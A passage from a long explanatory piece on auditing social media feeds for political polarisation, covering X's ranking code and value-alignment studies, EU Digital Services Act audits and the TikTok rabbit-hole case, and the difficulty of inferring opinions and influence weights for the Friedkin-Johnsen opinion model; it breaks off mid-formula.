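More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether X promotes the values its users hold. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024 and measured participants' views on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules. A language model then identified which of these values were expressed in each post from the accounts participants followed. By comparing the posts that reached the For You feed with those that didn't, the researchers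 worked out which values the algorithm promotes.

They compared the results with participants' own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when they are in opposite orders. The average was 0.30 for the accounts people followed, so users generally follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted from those accounts. The table gives the correlations by party, along with those for participants' own likes, reposts and replies.

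| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more such posts. This is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues didn't test it causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 events from 149 people. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm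 Disagrees With You* (2026) goes too far in claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, people's likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, matched their values fairly well.

The replies are also relevant to whether an engagement-based feed shows users more opposing views, which would lower polarisation in the FJ model. The study can't settle this, because values aren't the same as political opinions and it covers only posts from accounts that users already follow. It suggests that an auditor should measure what a feed promotes before assuming what its objective is.

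### What X's published code leaves out

X replaced the system behind those feeds and published code for the new one in January 2026. The new system collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and searches for others from accounts they don't. It scores the candidates using a transformer (the type of neural network used in large language models) that X adapted from xAI's language model, Grok. The transformer uses the user's recent activity to predict how likely they are to like, reply to or repost each candidate, among other actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking the author, and adds up the results.

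X left the values of those weights out of the January release, as well as the trained model that it runs and the data it trained the model on. A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose that the model predicts the following for Ann:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| From Ben, her ally | 10% | 1% |
| From Carl, her opponent | 1% | 5% |

If likes and replies both have weight 1, Ben's post scores 0.11 and Carl's 0.06, so Ben's comes first. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, Ben's post scores 0.37 and Carl's 1.36. Carl's post comes first once the weight on replies exceeds 2.25. Without knowing that weight, someone who had read every line of the code couldn't tell whether the ranking fills a feed with allies or opponents.

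Even the weights wouldn't be enough, because the probabilities come from the trained model. In older ranking systems, engineers wrote many of the rules by hand, and a reviewer could look for one that favoured a certain kind of post. X has removed most such rules from the new system. Its rankings now depend mainly on numbers the model learned from users' behaviour, so the same code trained on different data could rank posts differently. Even with the full model, an auditor would have to test its outputs by feeding it examples and seeing what it ranked highly.

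Reading the code is still useful because it shows which actions the system predicts and where posts can come from, and it could reveal an explicit rule that boosts a particular account. But X can retrain the model or change a weight without altering the published code, and outsiders can't confirm that its servers run this code. A record of the posts that users received avoids both problems.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

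In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already obliges platforms to examine the risks of their ranking. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, describe the main duties:

- Article 34 requires platforms to assess systemic risks every year, including any that their recommender systems create. The risks fall into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic discourse and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being.
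- Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they identify.
- Article 37 requires independent audits, which firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry out.
- Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to platform data.

Polarisation isn't one of the four categories. An auditor could treat it as a threat to civic discourse, but would have to justify doing so. The rules don't prescribe a metric either. The European Commission's regulation on DSA audits defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks", and auditors must justify the methods they choose. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) adds that the DSA sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, which leaves the Commission to judge each case. An auditor could therefore submit the FJ indices, a survey experiment or a count of posts, as long as the evidence was relevant and reliable.

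Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed a standard that draws on financial auditing, so they inspected documents, interviewed managers and checked that controls worked at the time of the visit. These methods suit an accounting system better than a feed that responds to each user.

It also means that auditors may rely on what a platform says about itself. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who only checked that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this.

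They recommend sock-puppet audits as a remedy. They aren't neutral, since Pecher is one of them and their institute builds such audits. They also analysed only what the reports said about advertising, transparency and the protection of minors, not about the systemic risks in Article 34. But their basic case for audits applies to those risks too, because documents alone can't show what a feed recommends.

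### Access to data

Only the platform has a full record of who saw a post, even when the post is public. An outside auditor therefore needs internal data to build an exposure graph for real users, or to fill in the X and Y matrices that Zhou and colleagues had to estimate. Article 40 gives vetted researchers who study systemic risks access to such data. Article 40(12) separately covers data that is already public, and Pecher and colleagues rely on it to justify running automated accounts, which TikTok's terms of service forbid.

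Platforms haven't always cooperated with researchers. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. It had accused TikTok of a similar failure in preliminary findings that October, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

If a platform refuses access, auditors can still use sock puppets or ask volunteers to share their feeds. These methods can show how often a certain kind of user sees hostile posts, but they don't yield the complete network that auditors need to compute the FJ indices or calculate how opinions would spread among millions of people. Exposure audits are therefore easier to carry out without a platform's help.

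### The cases against X and TikTok

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced in January that it would look further into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, extending an investigation open since December 2023. The extended investigation includes the switch to the Grok-based ranker, which X had just announced. On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about Grok's other functions on X, which also covers the spread of manipulated sexual images.

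The Commission has gone further with TikTok, preliminarily finding on 6 November 2026 that the For You feed breaches the DSA by leading users into "rabbit holes", or long runs of similar videos. The harms described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concern mental health and body image, not political opinion.

The investigators' methods are still relevant to an audit of polarisation. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were investigating the effect of repetition. One official said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

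TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated exposure could harm users. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that the company didn't measure this risk properly. TikTok rated it only as part of a broad category that also covers excessive use and social comparison. It rated that category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges.

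The main safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, is supposed to break up runs of similar videos that follow the rules. The number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. As Isola points out, a user might still get a fifth video in a row on the same theme. TikTok could have checked this by counting how often such runs occur and how long they last, with and without dispersion. This exposure audit wouldn't require a model of anyone's state of mind.

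The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and to stop relying on how long they watch. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

Martin also reports that the Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy is understandable, since a company that knew how the test accounts behave could treat them differently from real users. But it weakens one of the main arguments for auditing exposure, that anyone can repeat the test. The Commission could publish its methods after a case closes, or let independent researchers repeat the tests under confidentiality.

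### Exposure doesn't show that opinions moved

The main weakness of an exposure audit is that people can see a post without changing their minds. In Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, cutting the share of like-minded posts by 17.5 percentage points had no detectable effect on attitudes. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by only 2.5 points, among other changes, yet moved people's views to the right. An auditor with only the exposure data would probably have expected a larger effect on Facebook.

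Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect by asking people how each post made them feel about the other side. But someone annoyed by a post while answering a survey may have forgotten it by the next day.

A record of exposure also doesn't show which changes are harmful. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the posts that participants said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's own politics. Someone worried about hostility would prefer this feed, but someone worried about filter bubbles might not. Counting posts can't settle which feed is better, because the two disagree about how the posts affect readers.

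The same problem affects the simplest measure, the share of posts from the other side. An auditor who reports a fall in that share as a rise in polarisation assumes that people move towards the opinions they read, as they do in the FJ model. If insults from opponents push readers further away, the fall could be an improvement. The auditor could report the share without judging it, but a regulator deciding whether a platform has harmed civic discourse would still need to know whether the change was good or bad.

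## Can opinions be inferred from behaviour?

The FJ model gives a formula for how posts affect their readers, but it takes as input users' innate opinions, meaning what they would have thought without anyone's influence. An auditor has to infer these from behaviour, such as whom users follow, what they like and what they write. The auditor first estimates the opinions users express, z, and then works out the innate opinions, s.

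Chitra and Musco took both steps, using the tone of people's posts for z and running the model backwards to get s. Zhou and colleagues took only the first step, scoring users by the accounts they follow and treating those scores as innate opinions. This avoids the problems of running the model backwards, but users may have followed some of those accounts because of years of recommendations and pressure from friends.

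### Followed accounts

Zhou and colleagues' scores come from Barberá's method, which assumes that people prefer to follow politicians and news outlets whose positions are close to their own. The method places users and political accounts on the same scale. The further apart a user and an account are, the less likely the user is to follow it, after allowing for how popular the account is and how many accounts the user follows. The method then estimates the positions that best fit who actually follows whom.

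These scores are imprecise for anyone who follows only a few political accounts. A user who picks right-wing accounts 70% of the time and left-wing ones 30% of the time should score 0.4 on the simpler formula (R − L)/(R + L), which Haroon and colleagues used for videos. But if they follow only three such accounts, the score can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.53. With 30 accounts, the standard deviation falls to 0.17.

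A left–right score also doesn't reveal what someone thinks about a particular issue. A user who follows mostly Republicans may support vaccination, and a journalist may follow politicians they would never vote for.

### Text

Posts can reveal opinions on specific issues. In stance detection, a classifier labels whether each post supports, opposes or is neutral towards a target, such as a policy. The auditor can average the labels of a user's posts to get an expressed opinion between −1 and 1.

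The accuracy of stance detection varies widely, so accuracy on one platform or issue is a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) reports that, on three standard datasets, two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, labelled between 62% and 78% of posts correctly after training on examples from the same dataset. A language model given only an instruction labelled between 52% and 58% correctly, though its score may have been lower because it was told to choose "neutral" whenever the stance was unclear. In Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit, by contrast, a language model identified the stance of videos correctly at least 90% of the time.

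Researchers also disagree about whether training on labelled examples helps. *TruthStance* (2026), which studies conversations on Truth Social, avoids such training because earlier research found that it made large language models worse at detecting stance. Google's Gemini, given a few examples in its prompt, did best in that comparison. An auditor investigating a new issue would rarely have thousands of labelled posts anyway.

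The auditor needs enough labelled posts to check the classifier. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centres, two experts agreed on rules for labelling posts and then labelled a sample by hand. The researchers compared each language model's labels with each expert's. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a model and an expert agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

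A classifier that makes many mistakes doesn't necessarily ruin an audit. Suppose every post is either for or against a policy, and the classifier mislabels a quarter of the posts in each camp. Over many posts, someone who always supports the policy will average 0.5 instead of 1, and someone who always opposes it will average −0.5 instead of −1. This halves every distance between opinions under both feeds, so the ratio of one feed's P to the other's stays the same.

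Classification errors matter more when they depend on a user's place in the network. People who argue with opponents may write more sarcastic posts, which a classifier could easily misread, and their ties connect the two sides. *SICI* (2026) investigates which features of a post cause language models to misclassify its stance. Such research could help auditors identify users whose scores are unreliable.

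### Users can only like what the feed shows them

Likes are more plentiful than political posts, but they depend on the ranking that the auditor is trying to judge. Suppose Ann likes 30% of the posts she sees from her own camp and 10% of those from the other. The mixed feed shows her 50 posts from each camp, so on average she likes 15 from her own and 5 from the other. If the auditor divides the difference between these numbers by their total, she scores 0.5. The sorted feed shows her 95 posts from her own camp and 5 from the other, so on average she likes 28.5 and 0.5, and her score rises to 0.97.

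Ann's tastes haven't changed. But if the other three users behave in the same way, the auditor will report that P has almost quadrupled.

Dividing likes by the number of posts shown solves this, since Ann's rates are 30% and 10% under both feeds. It requires exposure records, and it works badly when a feed shows very few opposing posts. With only five posts from the other camp, there is a 59% chance that Ann won't like any of them.

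Follows are harder to correct. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to X's algorithm began following more conservative activists, so a score based on follows would show them moving to the right. Their survey answers also moved to the right, but an auditor who had only the follows couldn't tell whether people's opinions had changed or X had just recommended different accounts.

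### Silent users and hidden opinions

In the FJ model, a person who never posts can't influence anyone, but their opinion counts towards P as much as anybody else's. An auditor who leaves out silent users measures polarisation only among people who post, and they may have stronger views. The auditor could instead assume that silent users think like their contacts. If Dora never posted under the mixed feed, the auditor would average Ben's 1/3 and Carl's −1/3 and give her an opinion of 0 instead of −1/3. The measured P would then be 0.306 instead of 0.444.

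Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized opinion dynamics over networks*, developed a way to estimate influence when some opinions are missing at any given time. It relies on correlations between people's opinions, and its errors grow with the inverse square of the probability of observing an opinion, so seeing each person's opinion a tenth as often makes the errors about 100 times larger. The auditor also has to know how likely each person is to reveal an opinion. If people speak up mainly when their friends agree, that probability depends on the opinions the auditor wants to estimate.

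Some users post opinions they don't hold, or keep quiet about a subject because their employer might read what they write. In the FJ model, every gap between innate and expressed opinion comes from the user's contacts, so the auditor would mistake the employer's influence for the feed's.

A confidential survey could avoid some of these problems. Neumann, Dong and Peng (2024), in *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, prove that the number of expressed opinions needed to estimate polarisation per user depends on the permitted error but not on network size. A few thousand randomly chosen users could therefore be enough to estimate P under the current feed. Predicting P under a different feed is harder because it also requires the innate opinions of respondents' contacts, and of their contacts in turn, and a random sample will include very few of these people.

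### Legal limits

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions. Exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and research under legal safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection extends to data that reveal sensitive information only by inference. A score calculated from someone's likes could therefore count as a political opinion, even if that person has never written about politics.

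An auditor has a stronger case for using a public post that endorses a party than for using a pattern of likes. The platform could also do the calculation on its own servers and release only P and D, so that no individual scores leave the company. But it would then have a file on every user's politics, which it could be tempted to use for other purposes.

### From expressed to innate opinions

Once the auditor has z, the equation s = (I + L)z gives the innate opinions. For a single user, it says

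sᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

If Ann expresses an opinion further to the left than those of the people she hears from, then in the model they have pulled her to the right, and her innate opinion is further left than the one she expresses. Calculating it requires only her expressed opinion, her contacts' expressed opinions and the weights between them. Neumann and colleagues can estimate 10,000 innate opinions in under a second on a network of more than 4 million users, with errors of about 0.001. But they assume that the auditor knows the weights and can look up anyone's expressed opinion exactly.

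Real estimates of z contain errors, and running the model backwards magnifies them because, as *Towards Consensus* points out, the model contracts innate opinions into expressed ones. If the errors in z are independent and have standard deviation σ, the error in user i's innate opinion has standard deviation

σ √((1 + dᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²)

where dᵢ is the user's total tie weight. Under the mixed feed, Ann's error is 3.3 times σ. For a typical user in Chitra and Musco's Reddit network, with 32 ties of weight 1, it is 33.5 times σ.

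Much of this error disappears when the auditor runs the model forwards again to predict opinions under another feed. The table shows the average results of adding independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the four users' opinions under the mixed feed.

| | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Innate spread | 4 | 5.72 |
| P under the mixed feed | 0.444 | 0.564 |
| P under the sorted feed | 2.778 | 3.083 |

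Dividing the average P under the sorted feed by the average under the mixed feed gives about 5.5, compared with the true 6.25, whereas the estimated innate spread is 43% too high. The ratio between two feeds is therefore more reliable than either feed's P as a share of the innate spread, though this kind of noise makes the sorted feed look less harmful than it is. Chitra and Musco clip innate opinions at −1 and 1, which interferes with the cancellation because running the model forwards from the clipped values no longer gives back the opinions that went in.

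The equation also holds only if opinions have settled under the feed whose weights the auditor uses. For example, the four users might have settled at ±1/3 under the mixed feed when the platform switches to the sorted one. If the auditor surveyed them the next day, before their opinions had changed, and used the sorted feed's weights, the equation would give innate opinions of ±0.4 instead of ±1.

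### One snapshot fits every strength of influence

Even with perfect measurements of settled opinions, the auditor still has to know how strongly contacts influence one another. Let c be a number that multiplies every tie weight in both feeds. (Zhou and colleagues' C applied only to the ties that a feed adds.) The auditor observes opinions of ±1/3 under the mixed feed, chooses a value of c, works out the innate opinions and predicts what would happen under the sorted feed. The predicted ratio of the sorted feed's P to the mixed feed's is

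((1 + 2c) / (1 + 0.2c))²

| c | Inferred innate opinions | Predicted opinions under the sorted feed | P relative to the mixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.333 | ±0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | ±0.400 | ±0.392 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | ±0.667 | ±0.606 | 3.3 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±0.833 | 6.25 |

Every row fits the observed opinions exactly. If c is 1, the users have extreme innate opinions, and hearing from the other side has moderated them. If c is 0, they are moderates and nobody influences them, so the choice of feed makes no difference to their opinions. Values above 1 are impossible because they would put the innate opinions outside the scale of −1 to 1, but the data don't rule out any of the lower values.

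Collecting expressed opinions on more issues doesn't help, because whatever weights the auditor assumes, s = (I + L)z gives innate opinions for each issue that reproduce the data perfectly. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) distinguishes between structural identifiability, meaning that ideal data would reveal a model's parameters, and practical identifiability, meaning that limited and noisy data would. With a single snapshot, c is not structurally identifiable, so a larger sample or a better stance classifier can't recover it.

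### Influence or like-minded friends?

Sociologists face the same problem when they try to explain why friends resemble each other. Friends may have influenced one another, or they may have become friends because they were already alike (homophily). Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian to jump. Or they may have met through a love of roller coasters and both enjoy taking risks. Stopping Joey would help save Ian only in the first case.

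Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data can't distinguish social influence from people's tendency to befriend others like themselves when an unrecorded trait affects both friendships and behaviour. Knowing who acted first isn't enough, because a friend's past behaviour is a clue to the shared trait and so helps to predict a person's future behaviour even without any influence. Assuming that the relationships between the variables are linear, as they are in the FJ model, doesn't solve the problem either.

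A difference between the two directions of one-way ties isn't enough to establish influence. If Ian considers Joey a friend but Joey doesn't consider Ian one, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. An auditor might therefore look for a difference between the two directions on a platform where many users follow people who don't follow them back. But Shalizi and Thomas show that such differences can appear in a simulated network with no influence at all, if the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

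*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives another explanation, that people with ties to each other often share surroundings. Ann and Ben might both change their minds after watching the same televised debate, and an auditor who saw only their posts might conclude that Ben had persuaded Ann.

Ranked feeds make homophily a bigger problem because an engagement-based algorithm selects posts that match what a user already likes. High tie weights will therefore tend to connect people who would have agreed anyway. However, Shalizi and Thomas also show that influence becomes identifiable if researchers observe the traits that determine who has a tie to whom. These traits are seldom recorded for ordinary friendships, but a platform can log everything its ranking algorithm uses. An auditor could then compare users who had the same inputs but happened to see different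 posts, for example because the ranking is partly random. This would cover only exposure due to the algorithm, since users' own reasons for following someone would remain unrecorded.

### What it takes to recover tie weights

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people who influenced them. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which groups of four recorded their opinions, discussed an issue for 15 minutes and recorded their opinions again. The participants then distributed chips to show how much weight they had given themselves and each of the others. Few people could assign such weights to several hundred accounts they follow.

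Ravazzi and colleagues also set out what researchers need to infer how much people influence each other when they can't ask them. If researchers know everyone's opinions before and after influence, each issue provides one equation per person, so a network of n people requires about n different issues. Researchers also need to know how susceptible each person is to influence. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a person gives less weight to both their innate opinion and other people's, and more to their current opinion, because this slows the person down without changing where they end up. Chitra and Musco's version of the model avoids this ambiguity by giving no weight to a person's current opinion.

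Nobody could survey a million users on a million issues. If most people listen to only a few others, methods for sparse networks need far fewer issues. The general guarantee requires at least twice as many issues as a person has influential contacts, so for someone with ten such contacts it requires at least 20 issues. But exposure graphs aren't always sparse, and Zhou and colleagues' topic method links about a third of all pairs of users.

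An auditor with exposure records is better placed than these researchers, because the records already show who reaches whom and in what proportion. The main unknown is c, which the auditor might be able to estimate from a single issue if they also knew users' opinions before any influence. Researchers in a laboratory can record those opinions when people enter the room, but users of a platform have already been reading each other's posts for years.

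An observer who watches opinions change does not need to know people's innate opinions, which are fixed and so drop out when each reading is subtracted from the next. Liell-Cock, Manchester and Shi (2020), in *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems*, show that n + 2 successive readings of the opinions of n people are enough to recover all the weights, provided that the readings are exact and no person's path is a combination of other people's. They consider this a privacy threat and propose masking the weights with random noise that gradually fades.

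In the four-user network, the auditor could find c from three readings. After everyone switches from the mixed feed to the sorted one, each change in Ann's opinion is 60% as large as the one before if c is 1, and 45% as large if c is 0.5. But the auditor would need to know how long one step of the model takes in real life. If c is 1 and the auditor takes a reading only at every second step, each change will be 36% as large as the one before, and the auditor will wrongly infer that c is 1/3.

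Noise and missing data sharply raise the requirements. In Ravazzi, Hojjatinia and colleagues' simulations of 50 people with three contacts each, the better of two methods needed about 50,000 samples to work out who influenced whom, even with everyone's opinion observed every time. Collecting that many at one sample a day would take about 137 years. *Social System Inference from Noisy Observations* (Mao, Hovakimyan and colleagues, 2020) extends the FJ model to include confirmation bias and a preference for novelty. Its method for separating these from ordinary influence requires information sources such as news media to take one extreme position for a while and then the opposite one, which an auditor could hardly ask them to do.

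Auditors also don't know which contacts each person pays attention to. Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, simulated people who each responded to one contact at a time, and then estimated the strength of influence as if everyone had responded to the average of all their contacts. The estimate was 59% too low. If the true c were 1, an auditor who underestimated it by that much would predict a 2.8-fold increase in P under the sorted feed instead of a 6.25-fold increase.

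Thompson and colleagues also fitted their model to 15 real datasets, and allowing for unobserved attention improved its predictions on 14 of them. They do not claim that the contacts caused the changes. Exposure records would show which posts reached a user, but not which ones the user took seriously.

All these methods assume that the model whose parameters they estimate generated the data. *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond* (Starnini et al., 2025) makes this point about such research in general. The methods will produce tie weights even if opinions don't follow the FJ model.

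### Yes-or-no answers

Most opinion data are coarser than these methods require, since a stance classifier or a poll may only show whether someone is for or against. Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, study the case where each person reports 1 if their opinion is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They check whether any FJ model within a given range could have produced the sequence of answers, rather than looking for a single best estimate.

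To make the search manageable, they round initial opinions and stubbornness to a few possible values and use a computer program to search the combinations. If none of the rounded models comes close to the answers, they can rule out the whole range of values. If one fits, the FJ model may be right, but so may other models. In a simulated group of ten people, the program could find several combinations that reproduced exactly the same answers.

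The method also needs an initial estimate of the influence weights, so the auditor can't use it to find the missing c. It could help the auditor reject an implausible combination of weights and opinions. Xing and colleagues have tested it only on simulated networks of up to 200 people and leave real datasets to future work.

In the four-user network, an auditor would learn very little from yes-or-no answers. With a threshold of zero, Ann and Ben answer yes and Carl and Dora answer no, whichever feed they use and for any value of c. The answers would be identical under two feeds whose P could differ by a factor of 6.25.

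### Indices that don't need opinions

Auditors can avoid estimating opinions by averaging over all the opinions users might hold. Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie take this approach in *Quantifying and minimizing risk of conflict in social networks*. If each of the four users is equally likely to have an innate opinion of +1 or −1, there are 16 possible combinations. Averaged over all of them, P is 0.262 under the mixed feed and 0.778 under the sorted one, a ratio of 3.0.

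The auditor doesn't have to go through the combinations one by one. When innate opinions are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average P is

Σ 1/(1 + λ)²

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, leaving out the single zero that every connected network has. Eigenvalues are numbers that a computer can calculate from L alone. They are 2, 2 and 4 for the mixed feed, and 0.2, 3.8 and 4 for the sorted feed. Since no one's opinions enter the calculation, the auditor doesn't need to infer anybody's politics.

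The ratio of 3.0 is lower than the 6.25 for the users' actual opinions because the average includes combinations in which the sorted feed reduces polarisation. If Ann and Carl held one view and Ben and Dora the other, the sorted feed would give most weight to people who disagree, and P would fall from 0.444 to 0.174. A real algorithm that promotes posts from like-minded people would rarely do this. Averaging over all possible opinions ignores the match between opinions and exposure, which is the main concern about filter bubbles.

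A worst-case index uses the opinions that give the highest P for a given innate spread. In this example, the worst case is the actual division between the two camps, so the ratio is again 6.25. Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie find that changing a network to minimise average-case conflict often fails to reduce the worst case, but minimising the worst case generally reduces both. An auditor who doesn't know users' opinions should therefore report the worst case alongside the average.

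Both versions still require knowing c. The average-case ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.7 when c is 0.5, and it is 1 when c is 0.

### Trying both feeds

The most direct way to find c is to give everyone in a network one feed, wait for opinions to settle, and then switch them all to the other. If the four users move from ±0.333 to ±0.606, c is 0.5, and if they move to ±0.833, it is 1. More generally, if r is the ratio of the new opinions to the old ones, then

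c = (r − 1) / (2 − 0.2r)

With many separate communities, an auditor could randomly assign a feed to each community. Homophily would then no longer confound the comparison, because users' similarities wouldn't determine which communities got the sorted feed. The auditor should measure opinions with a survey, since likes would depend on the posts each feed showed.

In principle, an auditor could also estimate c, though less precisely, from the existing field experiments that changed only individual users' feeds. If only Ann switches and her contacts' opinions stay fixed, her opinion rises by 0.15 when c is 0.5 and by 0.20 when c is 1. If everyone switches, the increases are 0.27 and 0.50, which are much easier to tell apart.

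An auditor who has run such an experiment already knows how polarisation differs between the two feeds without using the FJ model. The model would be useful for feeds that nobody has tried. If the experiment gave a c of 0.5 and the platform then proposed a feed with weights of 1.5 on the ally and 0.5 on the opponent, the auditor could predict a P 78% higher than under the mixed feed without another experiment, as long as users' opinions move as the model assumes.

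## Do users' opinions move as the model says?

An auditor who knew every innate opinion and tie weight would still have to assume that people respond to posts by averaging. The FJ model has better experimental support for this assumption than its rivals. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo that it is the only model of opinion change tested in a sustained series of experiments with people. Friedkin and his collaborators ran much of that series themselves, and they studied small groups rather than social media.

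### Experiments with small groups

As in the laboratory experiment in the previous section, researchers can test the model by putting participants' initial opinions and reported weights into it, then comparing its predictions with participants' opinions after the discussion. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo extend the theory in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* to small groups whose members' influence on each other can change as they discuss a sequence of issues.

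Friedkin and Bullo's *How Truth Wins in Opinion Dynamics Along Issue Sequences* (2017) deals with questions that have a right answer. According to UC Santa Barbara, they wanted to understand why groups often settle on a false answer even when members could explain to each other how to find the true one. Someone who knows how to solve an arithmetic puzzle can demonstrate the method to the rest, but nobody can do that in an argument about immigration. The model's success on such tasks is therefore only weak evidence that people average the political opinions of strangers.

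The experiments also give the model information that an auditor lacks, because participants reported how much weight they gave themselves. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, distinguish the general FJ model, in which people differ in their susceptibility to influence, from the restricted version, which puts a weight of 1 on everyone's innate opinion. They complain that researchers call both versions "Friedkin–Johnsen", which makes it unclear which version a result applies to. An auditor who uses the restricted version gives everyone the same weight and takes the ties from exposure records, so even a perfect fit in the laboratory wouldn't validate the auditor's inputs.

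### Tests on online networks

Nobody has tested the model in this way on a large platform. *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (October 2026) still describes its validation as limited to small and medium-sized social settings. One obstacle is too little data. Xing and colleagues point out that online discussions usually reveal only a few opinions per person, far fewer than a researcher needs to fit a model to a large network.

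Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks*, describe their version of the model as validated on Twitter data. In this version, people update their opinions only when a post reaches them through someone they follow, whereas in the standard model they hear from all their contacts at every step. The data cover 26,321 users and 6,083 chains of reshared posts about the 2015 Nepal earthquake.

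Biondi and colleagues had data on users' reshares but not on their opinions. They assigned each user a starting opinion, applied their own update rule to the actual sequence of reshares, and called the result "real" opinion dynamics. This result closely matched a simplified simulation in which posts spread one at a time. The match shows that the simplification loses little, but it doesn't show that any user's opinion moved as the rule predicts.

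On average, users reshared only about 1.6% of the posts they saw, so opinions in the cascade version of the FJ model barely moved. The standard FJ model, with the same network and starting opinions, produced much larger changes. An auditor who calculates the equilibrium assumes that users have had enough contact to reach it, which may be wrong on a platform where most people share very little.

### Can averaging explain growing division?

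Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, raise a more basic objection. They call a process polarising only if it leaves people's opinions further apart than at the start. They prove that DeGroot's averaging cannot increase the disagreement index on a network with symmetric ties, even if people interact almost entirely with their own side. They argue that variants with stubborn people are not polarising either, so these models can explain why disagreement lasts but not why it grows.

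In the symmetric FJ model, equilibrium opinions minimise D plus internal conflict. Before any influence, everyone expresses their innate opinion, so internal conflict is zero. D at equilibrium therefore can't be higher than it was then. P can't rise above its starting value either, because of the conservation law in the first section.

If feeds do moderate users' opinions, the indices can be defended as a way to compare two feeds, because the one that moderates people less is still worse. But if users are becoming more extreme than they were when they joined, the symmetric model can't reproduce the change, and its ranking of the feeds may be wrong too.

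Dandekar and colleagues propose an alternative based on biased assimilation, the tendency to accept agreeable evidence readily and look for flaws in the rest. In a well-known 1979 experiment by the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues, people with opposing views saw the same inconclusive evidence and came away with more extreme opinions. In the alternative model, opinions run from 0 to 1, and a person with opinion x moves to

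x′ = (wx + x^β S) / (w + x^β S + (1 − x)^β (d − S))

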